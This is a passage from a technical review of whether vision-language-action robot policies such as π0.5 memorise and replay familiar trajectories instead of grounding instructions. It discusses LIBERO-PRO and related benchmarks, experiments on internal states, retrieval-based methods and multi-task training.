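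E[a − z | xₛ, s, o, g] ≈ E[a − z | xₛ, s, k(g)]

In the extreme case, where an instruction always goes with the same action, the target equals (a − xₛ)/(1 − s). The network can calculate this from the mixture and the action it memorised for that instruction, so it can reach zero loss without using the camera images.

If the same instruction goes with a 4 cm movement to the left in some scenes and to the right in others, the instruction alone no longer determines the target, and using the scene lowers the loss.

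The argument shows only that training permits replay, since a grounded policy would fit the same demonstrations equally well. It does not depend on flow matching, because squared-error regression also learns a conditional mean. Where the scene identifies the task, the same derivation applies to a policy that uses the scene to select which trajectory to replay. The training objective therefore does not determine which input a policy relies on.

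Chen and colleagues changed instructions or scenes in all four suites and classified 381 attempts by π0.5. In 69%, the robot followed a familiar behaviour: the original task in 52%, another trained task in 15%, and a mixture of tasks in the rest. It carried out the changed task, at least approximately, in 27%, and in 4% its movements collapsed and were unrecognisable. The table shows some of the changes. Attempts missing from a row are collapses.

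| Suite and change | Attempts | Did the original task | Did another trained task | Followed the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, different verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Goal, different object in the instruction | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Goal, several changes to the instruction | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Spatial, different destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Object, two objects exchanged | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 |
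| Object, target moved 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 |

The 69% depends on which changes the researchers chose. It rises to 87% if we exclude two kinds of change for which the familiar behaviour could still be right. One person classified all the attempts, and a second person who classified 117 of them agreed in 91% of cases on whether the behaviour was familiar. For GR00T N1.7, 73% of the classified attempts showed familiar behaviour, 14% followed the change and 13% collapsed.

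The 21 switches in the Goal suite are the best evidence for a key based on the instruction. The scene was the same for all ten tasks, so changing the instruction would not have made a policy that ignored language leave the original task. But some of the switches could have happened because the policy interpreted the new request correctly, had never learned the movements for it, and performed the closest task it had learned. A scripted controller completed 90 of 100 changed tasks in the Object suite, so those tasks were physically possible, but this does not show that π0.5 had the skills for every new request.

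In the Object suite, when the target moved by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. When two objects swapped places, the arm usually picked up whatever stood in the target's old place. Chen and colleagues then combined the changes by putting the wrong object in the familiar place and shifting it by 10 cm. In all nine attempts, the arm followed the wrong object to its new position. "Replay" here therefore means that the policy chose a familiar behaviour and used the camera to adjust the movement, rather than repeating fixed coordinates.

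### Reading and replacing the internal state

In π0.5, a vision-language model processes the image and the instruction, and a smaller network then generates the actions from the resulting internal state. Chen and colleagues examined whether that state shows which task the model has selected. They took 45 attempts in the Goal suite in which the robot had responded to a changed instruction by performing another trained task. Using the same image throughout each attempt's comparison, they computed the state for the changed instruction and for each of the ten training instructions, then ranked the ten by how similar their states were to that of the changed instruction.

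The task that the robot went on to perform ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases and among the top three in 43. By chance, it would rank first in four or five. Comparing only the words of the instructions ranked it first in 22, so overlapping vocabulary explains only part of the result. When the compared states came from different scenes, it ranked first in only 7 cases, because differences between the images obscured the effect of the instruction.

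This shows only a correlation, so the researchers also replaced the state while the robot was moving. They tested 50 pairs of tasks from the Object suite, four times each. The scene and the instruction belonged to one task, but at every prediction the action network received a state computed from the other task's starting image and instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with 0 of 200 with the original state. The robot completed the original task in every attempt without the replacement and in none with it. A similar replacement in GR00T N1.7 redirected 121 of 200 attempts.

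The state therefore influences where the arm goes. But no attempt completed the other task, probably in part because the replacement also left the action network without up-to-date visual information. For π0.5, usually either all four attempts in a pair were redirected (25 pairs) or none were (21 pairs). The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the image from that of the instruction, because the inserted state contained both from the other task.

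Two other tests come closer to isolating the instruction's effect. In the first, the researchers kept the image but made a single prediction using the state for a different training instruction. The predicted movement shifted towards the demonstrations of that instruction's task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44, against 0.18 for the other tasks (1 means the same direction). In the second, they used recordings from a real UR5e arm and replaced either the instruction part or the image part of the state. Replacing the instruction redirected the predicted movement to another object in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while replacing the image did so in about one fifth. However, the four objects were on the table together during training, so only the instruction identified the task. A grounded policy should also change its target when the instruction changes.

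### Scene or instruction?

Fang et al. and Chen et al. both found that policies performed familiar tasks when asked to do something else, but the two groups emphasise different causes. The table compares what it would explain if a policy chose which trajectory to replay using only the scene or only the instruction.

| Observation | Key based on the scene | Key based on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
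| Success without an instruction where each task has its own scene | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| About 10% success without an instruction in the Goal suite | Explains it | Explains it |
| Original task despite a new destination in the Spatial suite | Explains it | Explains it if the new wording still most resembles the original |
| Another trained task after a new instruction in the Goal suite | Does not explain it | Explains it |
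| Wrong object picked up after an exchange in the Object suite | Explains it if the scene still looks familiar | Explains it |

The fact that a policy follows a shifted object does not favour either account, because the policy can recognise the task from the background and still use the camera to locate the object it has chosen.

The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, and Chen and colleagues present theirs as a complement to the earlier one. The clearest evidence that models use the instruction to recall a trajectory comes from the Goal suite, where the scene does not identify the task. Fang and colleagues did not test changed tasks based on that suite. They also counted only whether the robot performed the requested task or the original one, so neither count would have included a switch to a third task.

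When the scene and the instruction point to different trained tasks, a policy's behaviour shows which one it follows. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) created this conflict in *When Listening Becomes Easier* with two tasks from the Spatial suite. They trained each task with its own camera angle, a set-up taken from a study of fragmented datasets, and swapped the angles for the test. They write the intended policy as π(A | U, T) and the shortcut policy as π(A | U, Z), where A is the action, T is the task in the instruction, U is the visual information needed to perform it, and Z is an irrelevant cue such as the camera angle. Both policies use U, so both can follow a moving object.

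The table shows how often each policy went for the bowl associated with the camera angle and how often it completed the instructed task. The *backbone* is the pretrained vision-language model inside a VLA.

| Policy | Followed the camera angle | Completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 45% | 4% |
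| SmolVLA without earlier training on robot actions | 17% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% |

All six models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine how strongly they relied on the camera angle. Size and general ability did not reliably predict it either. SmolVLA mostly avoided this shortcut despite being much smaller than π0.5, but a version of SmolVLA with the backbone that scored best on general benchmarks often followed the angle. SmolVLA was still unreliable, failing in other ways in 90% of the exchanged tests. On a real robot, where the cup's colour and a towel in the background both indicated the task, it still followed those cues in 27.5% of conflicting attempts.

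The result for π0.5 helps to reconcile the two accounts. The model followed the scene when the scene and the instruction each identified a trained task. In the Goal suite, the scene could not identify a task, and changed instructions often led the model to another trained task. This suggests that π0.5 relies on the scene when the scene identifies a task and otherwise on the instruction. The comparison is indirect because Gerigk and colleagues trained their version on two tasks, whereas Chen and colleagues tested a version trained on all four suites.

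Gerigk and colleagues also traced the conflict inside the networks. They blocked the action part of the network from using the image or the instruction, one layer at a time, and measured whether its internal state moved closer to the instructed task or to the task associated with the camera angle. Image information pulled the state towards the camera angle's task in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled it back towards the instructed task in later layers, but in the policies that relied on the camera angle, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

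Fang and colleagues suggest that instructions may have little influence partly because a VLA processes hundreds or thousands of image tokens but only dozens of language tokens. But when Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image, π0.5 still followed the camera angle in 79% of attempts where it conflicted with the instruction, which suggests that the balance of attention isn't the main problem.

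Gerigk and colleagues' own method, *task scrubbing*, worked better. Like Wen and colleagues' remedy for copying, it trains part of the network against an adversary, in this case a classifier trained to identify the task from the image features. For π0, scrubbing reduced reliance on the camera angle from 99% to 0% and raised success in the exchanged tests from 0% to 48%. For π0.5, it worked in two of three training runs, and success on the trained combinations fell from 66% to 45%. A new classifier could still identify the task from the image features after training, so scrubbing had not erased the cue. They think it made the cue too unstable during training for the policy to rely on.

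A policy can pass the exchanged test without being grounded. Both instructions appeared in training, so a policy could succeed by recognising the instruction and replaying its trajectory, provided it could adjust to the new camera angle. With only two tasks and no new requests, the test cannot show whether scrubbing produced a grounded policy or one that now selects a memorised trajectory by the instruction instead of the scene.

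## Failure on novel tasks and how tests reveal it

The mean trajectory in the four-step reach removes 96% of the loss but misses the object by 4 cm, so a gripper that tolerates errors up to 3 cm fails every time.

The loss averages squared distances over all the steps, but success depends only on whether the last distance is within the tolerance. Suppose a policy has partly learned to use the object's position, and at each step moves a fraction f of the correct distance sideways. It misses the object by 4(1 − f) cm, so it succeeds once f reaches 0.25. By then the loss has fallen by 97.7%. As f rises from 0 to 0.25, success goes from 0% to 100%, while the loss falls by less than 2% of its starting value.

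A policy with a higher loss can succeed more often. An arm that always reaches to the right has a remaining error of 10.6 square centimetres, twice that of the mean trajectory, but it picks up the object in half of the attempts. If the gripper tolerated a position error of 5 cm, the mean trajectory would succeed every time.

The training loss is even less informative about a novel task, because it averages over recorded steps and nobody recorded the new task. If asked to put the cup in the drawer, a replay policy would put it on the plate or just open the drawer, as in its demonstrations, and its training loss could still be nearly zero.

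### Three policies in four tests

Chen and colleagues sort tests by whether they change the right action. Let a*(o, g) be the action that the observation o and the instruction g require. A change to the scene or the instruction, from (o, g) to (o′, g′), is a *nuisance change* if

a*(o′, g′) = a*(o, g)

and a *counterfactual change* if the two actions differ. Painting the cup blue or rewording the request is a nuisance change. Exchanging the cup with a bowl, or asking for the bowl instead, is a counterfactual one. The table gives the results to expect from three idealised policies.

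| Policy | Trained instance | Nuisance change | Counterfactual change | Novel task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trajectory | Fails unless the tolerance is large | Same result as before the change | Fails unless the average path happens to fit | Fails |
| Replay | Succeeds | Succeeds if it still recognises the task | Fails by repeating a familiar movement | Fails by repeating a familiar movement |
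| Grounded | Succeeds | Succeeds if it still perceives the scene correctly | Succeeds if it can perform the movement | Succeeds only if it can combine or adapt movements it knows |

A replay policy and a grounded policy behave the same way on trained instances and under nuisance changes, because the familiar movement is still correct. Success on these tests therefore can't show which policy a model has learned, no matter how often it succeeds. Tests with counterfactual changes or novel tasks can reveal the difference because the familiar movement is wrong in those cases.

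Failure in those tests is harder to interpret than success, because the policy may lack the skill. A counterfactual change that needs only movements the robot already performs avoids this problem. The change must also be large enough to reveal memorisation, since π0.5 usually followed an object that had moved by only 10 cm.

### Benchmarks that a replay policy can pass

Many standard benchmarks for imitation contain neither kind of test. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) recorded one successful episode of MountainCar, a control problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. They then replayed its actions in 100 new episodes without using any observations. The average reward was −104.9, and the benchmark counts −110 or better as solved. On Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, they looked up the most similar recorded state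 at each step and copied the expert's action. This earned 3,530 points, compared with the expert's 3,536.

One maze benchmark uses different mazes for training and testing. A behaviour-cloning policy with a fairly large image network solved every training maze and 53% of the new ones. The start and goal were in the same corners of every maze, so "up" and "right" were always good guesses. With only 100 training mazes, ordinary overfitting may also explain much of the gap.

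LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which most VLA developers report results, tests policies on the tasks they trained on, each of which comes with 50 demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test keeps the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal, and changes only the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to see. In the table's terms, LIBERO tests trained instances or something very close to them.

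Scores on the four suites have nearly reached the maximum. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen policies, and nine averaged above 90%. The paper's own policy scored 97.2% and π0.5 scored 96.9%, a difference well within the sampling error of 2,000 attempts. These scores show that the policies can control the arm precisely enough to complete 40 familiar tasks.

### LIBERO-PRO and a misdirected instruction

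LIBERO-PRO changes the same tasks in five ways. It alters the objects' appearance, swaps their positions, rewords the instruction, sets a new task, or moves the scene to different surroundings. The position and task changes are counterfactual, and the other three are nuisance changes.

Zhou and colleagues first describe individual failures. A robot told to put the salad dressing in the basket made nearly the same movement when a tin of alphabet soup stood in the dressing's place, when the dressing was missing, and when the instruction was replaced with a string of random letters. In an example closer to a novel task, the robot could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction. Zhou and colleagues give no success rates for these examples.

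In the full benchmark, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded in the Goal suite after objects exchanged places, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts. All three scored close to zero on new tasks, but a fault in the released evaluation code makes those scores unreliable. LIBERO-PRO puts the changed instruction inside the task's definition file, but the code took the instruction from the file's name, which stayed the same. For example, if the task changed from putting the bowl on the stove to putting it on the plate, the policy would still be told to use the stove. The simulator would check the plate, so even a policy that followed instructions perfectly would score zero.

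Chen and colleagues applied the fix that the benchmark's maintainers recommend and reran the official π0.5 model, with 500 attempts for each entry in the table.

| Suite | Unchanged | Reworded | New appearance | Objects exchanged | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
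| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

The fix affects only the scores for reworded instructions and new tasks. Exchanging objects doesn't change the instruction, so the fault never distorted the scores for that test. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) cites an informal re-evaluation, posted in a discussion thread, in which passing the right instruction raised π0.5's average on new tasks from 4% to 26%. The new-task column above also averages 26%.

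The published claim of total collapse was too strong for π0.5, but the policy's success rate still falls by about 70 percentage points when the right action changes, compared with 1 point for new wording and 9 for a new appearance. GR00T N1.7 did worse after an exchange, with success rates between 0% and 2.2% in every suite. On new tasks, its success rate was 51.4% in Spatial and about 10% in each of the other suites.

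Chen and colleagues found the same gap on a real robot arm. They trained a policy on 400 demonstrations, all in one layout. The policy succeeded in all 40 attempts in that layout and in 19 of 20 with a paraphrased instruction. It succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts when the objects were in new positions and in 4 of 20 when they had swapped places.

### Failures that have nothing to do with replay

π0.5's score of 66.8% in the Long suite with altered objects does not fit the table of idealised policies, since a changed appearance should not matter to either a replay policy or a grounded one. Real policies can fail under nuisance changes because they no longer perceive the scene properly.

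LIBERO-Plus, another extension of LIBERO, varies the camera's viewpoint, the lighting, the background, the image noise, the wording of the instructions, the layout of the objects and the arm's starting position. Wei and colleagues report that OpenVLA, trained only on the original LIBERO data, had an average success rate of 15.6%, and 0.8% when the camera had moved. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 69.6%. It scored 93.3% with a new background but only 31.9% when the arm started in a different position.

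Changing the arm's starting position tests whether it can return to a familiar path, because the task stays the same but the first movements must change. This remains difficult even after targeted training. π0.5 trained on LIBERO-Plus's own data scored 97.3% under changed lighting but 41.7% from changed starting positions. A policy could still do well on most of LIBERO-Plus by reliably recognising the task and repeating the movements it learned for it.

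*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that corrected LIBERO-PRO, tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images, faulty joint readings and delayed commands. The goals and success checks stayed the same. The VLAs' success rates fell from 79% to 97% without disturbances to between 40% and 63% with them. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept only 0.5% of its normal success rate. Adding a distracting instruction nearly eliminated success for two of the VLAs, while several others kept more than 60% of their normal success rate.

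A low average score on a robustness benchmark is poor evidence that a policy has memorised trajectories, because even a grounded policy would fail if its camera images were unusable. Researchers therefore have to look at what the arm did when it failed. Flailing when the image is blurred is not a sign of replay, but smoothly completing the old task after a counterfactual change, as π0.5 often does, suggests that the policy is replaying a memorised trajectory.

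### Averages that reward replay

LIBERO-PRO summarises a policy by its average score over all the tests. Singh and Kanjilal object that this rewards replay, so they split the average. A policy that passed every test of appearance, wording and surroundings but failed every test of positions and tasks would average 60%, higher than any of the six earlier VLAs in their comparison.

| Policy | Overall average | Appearance and wording | Positions and tasks |
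|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 52% | 95% | 0% |
| π0 | 44% | 90% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 53% | 96% | 11% |
| X-VLA | 46% | 88% | 4% |
| RageVLA | 72% | 83% | 55% |

OpenVLA and π0.5 have almost the same overall average, although only one of them ever adapted to a moved object. The entries for the older policies come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which of those entries the instruction fault affects. With Chen and colleagues' corrected scores, π0.5 would have 26% in the last column instead of 11%.

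Singh and Kanjilal designed their own policy, RageVLA, to act on object positions. A separate vision module gives the action network a list of the objects in the scene and their estimated positions. They trained the policy on about 130,000 simulated demonstrations in which nearly every object and fixture is in a new place. On new tasks, its lead over the correctly instructed π0.5 comes entirely from the Object suite (96% against 10%) and the Long suite (42% against 18%). It did slightly worse in the other two.

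To test whether RageVLA used its list of object positions or recalled familiar paths, the researchers gave each object the position of the next one on the list during testing, while keeping the camera images correct. Success in the original LIBERO layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that recognised the familiar picture and repeated a stored path would have been unaffected, so the result is good evidence that RageVLA's movements depend on the positions it receives.

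Without the list, the policy still succeeded in 96.5% of attempts in the original layouts, but in only 69% after objects had swapped places. Singh and Kanjilal attribute the successes to the policy's remaining inputs, which also show where objects are. But those inputs should show a swapped layout equally well, so the gap may mean that without the list, the policy relies partly on where objects usually are.

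Singh and Kanjilal also moved the target by increasing distances. π0.5 succeeded in over 90% of attempts at 7 cm, about 60% at 14 cm and about 9% at 28 cm. At 28 cm, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts along one axis of the table and 49.5% along the other. Since the two policies learned from different data and receive different inputs, the comparison can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the inputs. Singh and Kanjilal work for the company that developed RageVLA, trained each version once, and tested only in simulation.

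### Stored trajectories that work in new places

Experiments with a real robot suggest that storing trajectories can be useful, despite the low scores after an exchange. The system in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) keeps every demonstration and deliberately replays one of them.

The Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3) method first chooses the stored demonstration whose description and object shape best match the current task. It then estimates how the object has moved or turned since the recording, and plans a path that puts the gripper in the same position relative to the object as in the demonstration. Finally, it replays the recorded movements, measured relative to the gripper, without further correction.

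The geometry takes one line. Singh and Kanjilal use it to generate training data, and MT3's alignment step relies on the same idea. Let Tₒ be the object's position and orientation in the recording, T̃ₒ its position and orientation now, and Tₑ the gripper's in the recording. The gripper should now go to

T̃ₑ = T̃ₒ Tₒ⁻¹ Tₑ

If the only stored demonstration of the four-step reach ends at an object 4 cm to the right, and the object is now 4 cm to the left, the formula moves the recorded endpoint 8 cm to the left, onto the object. One memorised trajectory can therefore solve both versions of the task, which the mean trajectory fails to do even though it is computed from demonstrations of both.

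Dreczkowski and colleagues compared MT3 with behaviour cloning in 3,450 attempts on a real robot arm. The objects could stand anywhere in an 80 by 45 cm area, turned by up to 180 degrees either way. One baseline learned a single policy for the whole movement. Three others split the movement into an approach and an interaction, as MT3 does, but used behaviour cloning for one or both parts.

With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, splitting the movement into two parts made learning about ten times as data-efficient, and retrieval beat cloning in both. MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than every other method with 50. The group then taught the robot 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each, in less than 24 hours of demonstration time.

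Splitting the movement helped even when every part was learned by cloning, so retrieval is only part of the explanation. The ranking may change with more data. The single cloned policy improved fastest between 10 and 50 demonstrations, while the split methods levelled off. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single policy to overtake the split methods eventually, although it did not in their tests. In the experiment that varied the number of demonstrations, each result comes from only 36 attempts on trained tasks or 24 on "unseen" ones, so small differences there mean little.

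Two features of the set-up matter more for the argument about replay. The "unseen" tasks used new objects with movements the robot had already learned, such as opening a different oven, so they were closer to new instances of familiar tasks than to novel tasks. All the methods also received a three-dimensional outline of the target object, separated from its surroundings, so the policy never had to work out which object the instruction meant. π0.5 often fails at that step after an exchange.

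### A diffusion policy as a lookup table

MT3 stores trajectories by design, but an ordinary neural policy may do much the same. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that a diffusion policy trained on few demonstrations works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one and outputting the action sequence that went with it.

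They trained a policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each of 30 positions, and then measured how closely its output matched the stored sequences. Their score is

S = 1 − d(r, 1) / d(1, 2)

where d(r, 1) is the average distance between the output and the nearest training sequence, and d(1, 2) is the distance between that sequence and the second nearest. An exact copy scores 1, and a path halfway between the two scores 0.5.

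When the researchers placed the cup between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the four neighbouring demonstrations. A policy that had learned how the movement depends on position should have produced an intermediate path. The policy also produced a sequence from the training set when shown pictures of a cat and a dog. The cup test is the stronger evidence because it has a correct answer, whereas no action is right for a picture of a cat. Even a policy that generalised well between cup positions might respond to such a picture with a familiar sequence.

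He and colleagues then built an explicit lookup table. An image encoder finds the nearest training example, and the robot executes the actions recorded for that example. They report that on fairly small datasets the table matched the diffusion policy's performance with 0.3% of the computing time and less than 1% of the memory. It can also warn when the nearest example is too far away, which an ordinary diffusion policy does not do.

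This fits Chew Chia and colleagues' finding that diffusion policies memorise single actions when observations rarely repeat. Both results come from small datasets, and He and colleagues expect that much larger ones could produce real generalisation between actions. The score measures only resemblance to the training data, so it does not show whether the recalled actions succeeded.

A table without an alignment step needs many entries. With a tolerance of 3 cm, stored reaches can be at most 4.2 cm apart on a square grid, so covering Dreczkowski and colleagues' work area takes about 209. If the robot must carry one object to another and both can stand anywhere in that area, a table of complete trajectories needs 209², or nearly 44,000. A policy that takes a new observation every few steps needs fewer, because it can switch to a better entry on the way. The number of entries still grows quickly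 with every object that can move independently.

### Where the fault lies

MT3 stores trajectories and still succeeds in new layouts. The failures on LIBERO-PRO come mainly from choosing the wrong movement or failing to fit it to the scene. Moving the target tests whether the policy can fit a movement to the scene, and π0.5 copes when the target moves a short distance but not a long one. Swapping two objects tests both the fit and the choice of movement. When π0.5 reaches smoothly for the wrong object, it has chosen the wrong movement but fitted it well to the scene. Chen and colleagues' experiments on the policy's internal state also suggest that the problem is the choice of movement.

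This division of the problem changes what a developer should repair. If a policy succeeds once it receives the correct object's position, as MT3 does, its stored movements are adequate, and the developer may only need to improve how it selects among them. The same could be true of the robot that can put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on but cannot do both on request. Dreczkowski and colleagues suggest using a separate planner to chain such single steps.

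Some novel tasks need a movement that no demonstration contains. A robot that has only pulled lids off cannot unscrew one by choosing a better recording or aligning it more accurately. Its policy has to produce a movement that it did not copy.

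## Multi-task training as a remedy

Suppose a robot learns to put each of ten objects into each of ten containers, and all twenty items are on the table in every demonstration, so the scene no longer shows which task to do. The average of the hundred paths leads to the middle of the table and completes none of the tasks. A replay policy would have to store all hundred paths, and many more if the items move between demonstrations. A policy that works out which object and container the instruction refers to only has to recognise twenty items, and it could also carry out pairings that nobody demonstrated.

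With two objects and two containers, there are four paths and four things, so storing the paths is no harder than learning the general rule. The rule's advantage grows with the number of tasks. Marty and colleagues' compression account predicts the same, since a learner should switch to a complex rule once the rule saves more bits on the data than it takes to describe. Multi-task training is an attempt to reach that point.

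The argument requires the tasks to share both scenes and movements. If the demonstrators recorded each pairing at a different table, a model could identify the task from the table alone. If no two tasks had a movement in common, the shortest description of the data would be a list of trajectories.

*Just Ask for Generalization* turns the idea into a three-step recipe. The developer first chooses a training method that can reach a low loss on very large and varied datasets, which for Jang means supervised learning. To get a policy for one task, the developer then trains on many related tasks and specifies the desired one at test time. Finally, the developer chooses a task input that distinguishes the tasks in the data but also works for tasks outside it. Jang recommends natural language, citing an image generator that drew a banana performing stand-up comedy even though he thought its training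 data contained no such picture.

The last step matters most for novel tasks. If the task input is a number from 1 to 100, users cannot request a task that has no number. A sentence such as "put the cup in the drawer" can be new even if all its words appeared in training. But a policy can also learn to map each training sentence to a memorised trajectory, and the recipe does not prevent this.

### An average of memorised tasks

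In a small regression problem, we can work out exactly what a model that memorises its tasks would do with a new one. Each task is a list of weights, w. The model receives a few examples from one task, each with an input x and an answer y = w·x + noise. It then has to predict the answer for another input without further training. This is *in-context learning*, because all the information about the current task is in the model's input.

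Suppose training uses M tasks equally often and the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ². The lowest possible expected squared error on those tasks then comes from predicting with the weights

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

This estimator stores every training task and averages them, weighting task i by the probability pᵢ, which is higher the better the task fits the examples. With no examples, every pᵢ is 1/M, so the estimate is the mean of the training tasks, the counterpart of the mean trajectory. After enough examples from one training task, its pᵢ is close to 1 and the estimator reproduces that task, as a replay policy does. The same memorising rule produces both shortcuts, depending on how much information the examples give about the current task.

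If the weights could be anything, and each came from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate would be *ridge regression*:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs, y lists the answers and I is the identity matrix. This formula stores no tasks.

The table compares the two for tasks with a single weight. The training tasks have weights −1 and 1, the new task has weight 0.5, and σ² is 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, every example has an input of 1 and an answer of exactly 0.5.

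| Examples seen | Average of memorised tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

After one example, the memorising estimator has almost settled on the wrong task, and more examples take it further from the right answer.

More training tasks reduce this error. With eleven tasks whose weights are spaced evenly from −1 to 1, any new weight in that range is within 0.1 of a stored one. But if each task had seven weights, the same coverage would take 11⁷ stored tasks, or about 19 million, while ridge regression would still need only one formula.

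The calculation also shows a weakness in the case for multi-task training. For any finite number of training tasks, the memorising estimator has the lowest expected loss on them, so minimising the loss never favours the general rule. The gap in loss between the two shrinks as tasks are added but never disappears. A network will move away from memorising if it lacks the capacity to store the tasks, or if its training is biased towards simple rules strongly enough to outweigh this small gap. Multi-task training therefore relies on the same bias towards simple rules that leads to shortcuts when there are few tasks. The formula doesn't predict how many tasks a robot policy needs before it moves away from memorising, because that depends on the network, the length of training and how much the tasks vary.

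### Novel tasks in two early experiments

In *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning*, Mandi, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to watch a video of one simulated robot arm doing a task and then do the same task with a different arm. They used seven tasks with 61 variations in total. In nut assembly, for example, the video shows which of three nuts goes on which of three pegs. To test the policy on a novel task, they trained it on all the tasks except one and tested it on that one. The table gives success rates for six such tests.

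| Task left out | Untrained network | Trained on the other tasks | Then fine-tuned on this task | Trained on this task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 2.5% | 5.0% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| Drawer | 1.2% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% |
| Press button | 0% | 5.0% | 51.1% | 73.9% |
| Stack blocks | 0% | 0% | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| Basketball | 0% | 0% | 72.8% | 67.5% |
| Nut assembly | 0% | 0% | 73.3% | 55.2% |

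The policy almost never completed a novel task from a video alone. The few successes came on the tasks with the simplest movements, and even an untrained network sometimes closed a drawer by bumping into it. Earlier training helped once the policy received demonstrations of the new task, especially on the three tasks where it had scored zero, so the policy had evidently learned something transferable.

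Training on more tasks could also make the policy worse at each one. A single model trained on all seven tasks did worse on six of them than separate models did. On pick-and-place, success fell from 88.5% to 42.1%.

Six or seven tasks are far fewer than the argument requires, and they have little in common. Each takes place in its own environment, with a door, a drawer or a set of pegs, so the policy can identify the task from the scene and needs the video only to choose a variation.

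*BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022), whose first author also wrote the recipe, came closer to the conditions of the argument. Its dataset has 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks, collected on 12 real robots with 6 to 15 household objects at random positions on the table. In about half the demonstrations, an earlier version of the policy attempted the task and a person took over whenever it was about to fail.

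The training tasks used two separate sets of objects, and most of the new tasks combined objects from both. A robot that had handled grapes in some tasks and a ceramic bowl in others might have to put the grapes in the ceramic bowl. Like putting the cup in the drawer, these tasks are new because the robot has to combine parts it learned separately. They do not require new kinds of movement. Mandi and colleagues point out that the 100 training tasks involve only nine skills.

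The best-known result from Jang and colleagues (2021) is an average success rate of 44% on 24 new tasks, for which the robot had no demonstrations, though their project page gives the number of tasks as 21. The average excludes every task on which the robot never succeeded. Across all 28 new tasks in the paper's results, the success rate was 38% with one distracting object on the table and 32% with four or five. Most of the rates for individual tasks appear to be based on only 10 or 20 attempts.

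A rate of 32% is low, but it is close to the 40% the policy achieved on 21 of its training tasks. Even on new tasks, the arm usually moved towards the right objects. Most failures happened in the last centimetre, when the gripper didn't close, didn't let go or narrowly missed the target. Imprecise control therefore seems to have limited the robot more than the novelty of the tasks did.

Multi-task training worked much better than single-task training. Jang and colleagues trained separate policies for four of the new tasks, each on more than 300 demonstrations, and none of them ever succeeded. The multi-task policy was given no demonstrations of those tasks. With four or five distracting objects present, it put a sponge in a tray in 82% of attempts, grapes in a red bowl in 75% and an apple in a paper cup in 33%, but it never succeeded in wiping a tray with a sponge. On a trained task with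 1,000 demonstrations, placing a bottle in a ceramic bowl, a policy trained on that task alone succeeded in 5% of attempts and the multi-task policy in 52%.

Videos of people worked much less well than sentences as task inputs, with 4% success on new tasks. When the researchers trained the video-processing network only to improve action prediction, it tended to overfit to the objects' initial arrangement. So the policy can rely on the scene as a shortcut even when the scene comes from the task video. To counter this, the researchers also trained the network to match each video to the sentence for the same task.

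### Pretraining on hundreds of tasks

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* is a larger and more careful study of multi-task training. The TRI LBM Team pretrained diffusion policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from public data and more than 500 of its own tasks. It then compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. In 1,800 attempts on real robots, the policies ran in random order and the evaluators did not know which one they were watching.

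On tasks from the pretraining data, fine-tuned policies did better overall than single-task policies, most clearly when conditions changed. In simulation, they were reliably better on 3 of 16 tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 under altered ones. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy was only about as good as the single-task policies in simulation, and worse on real robots under ordinary conditions. An error in data normalisation, which the team discovered after the tests, may partly explain this.

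For tasks outside the pretraining data, the team fine-tuned the pretrained policy on demonstrations and compared it with a single-task policy trained from scratch. In simulation, the pretrained policy needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to do as well. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, fine-tuning on 15% of the demonstrations gave better results than training from scratch on all of them.

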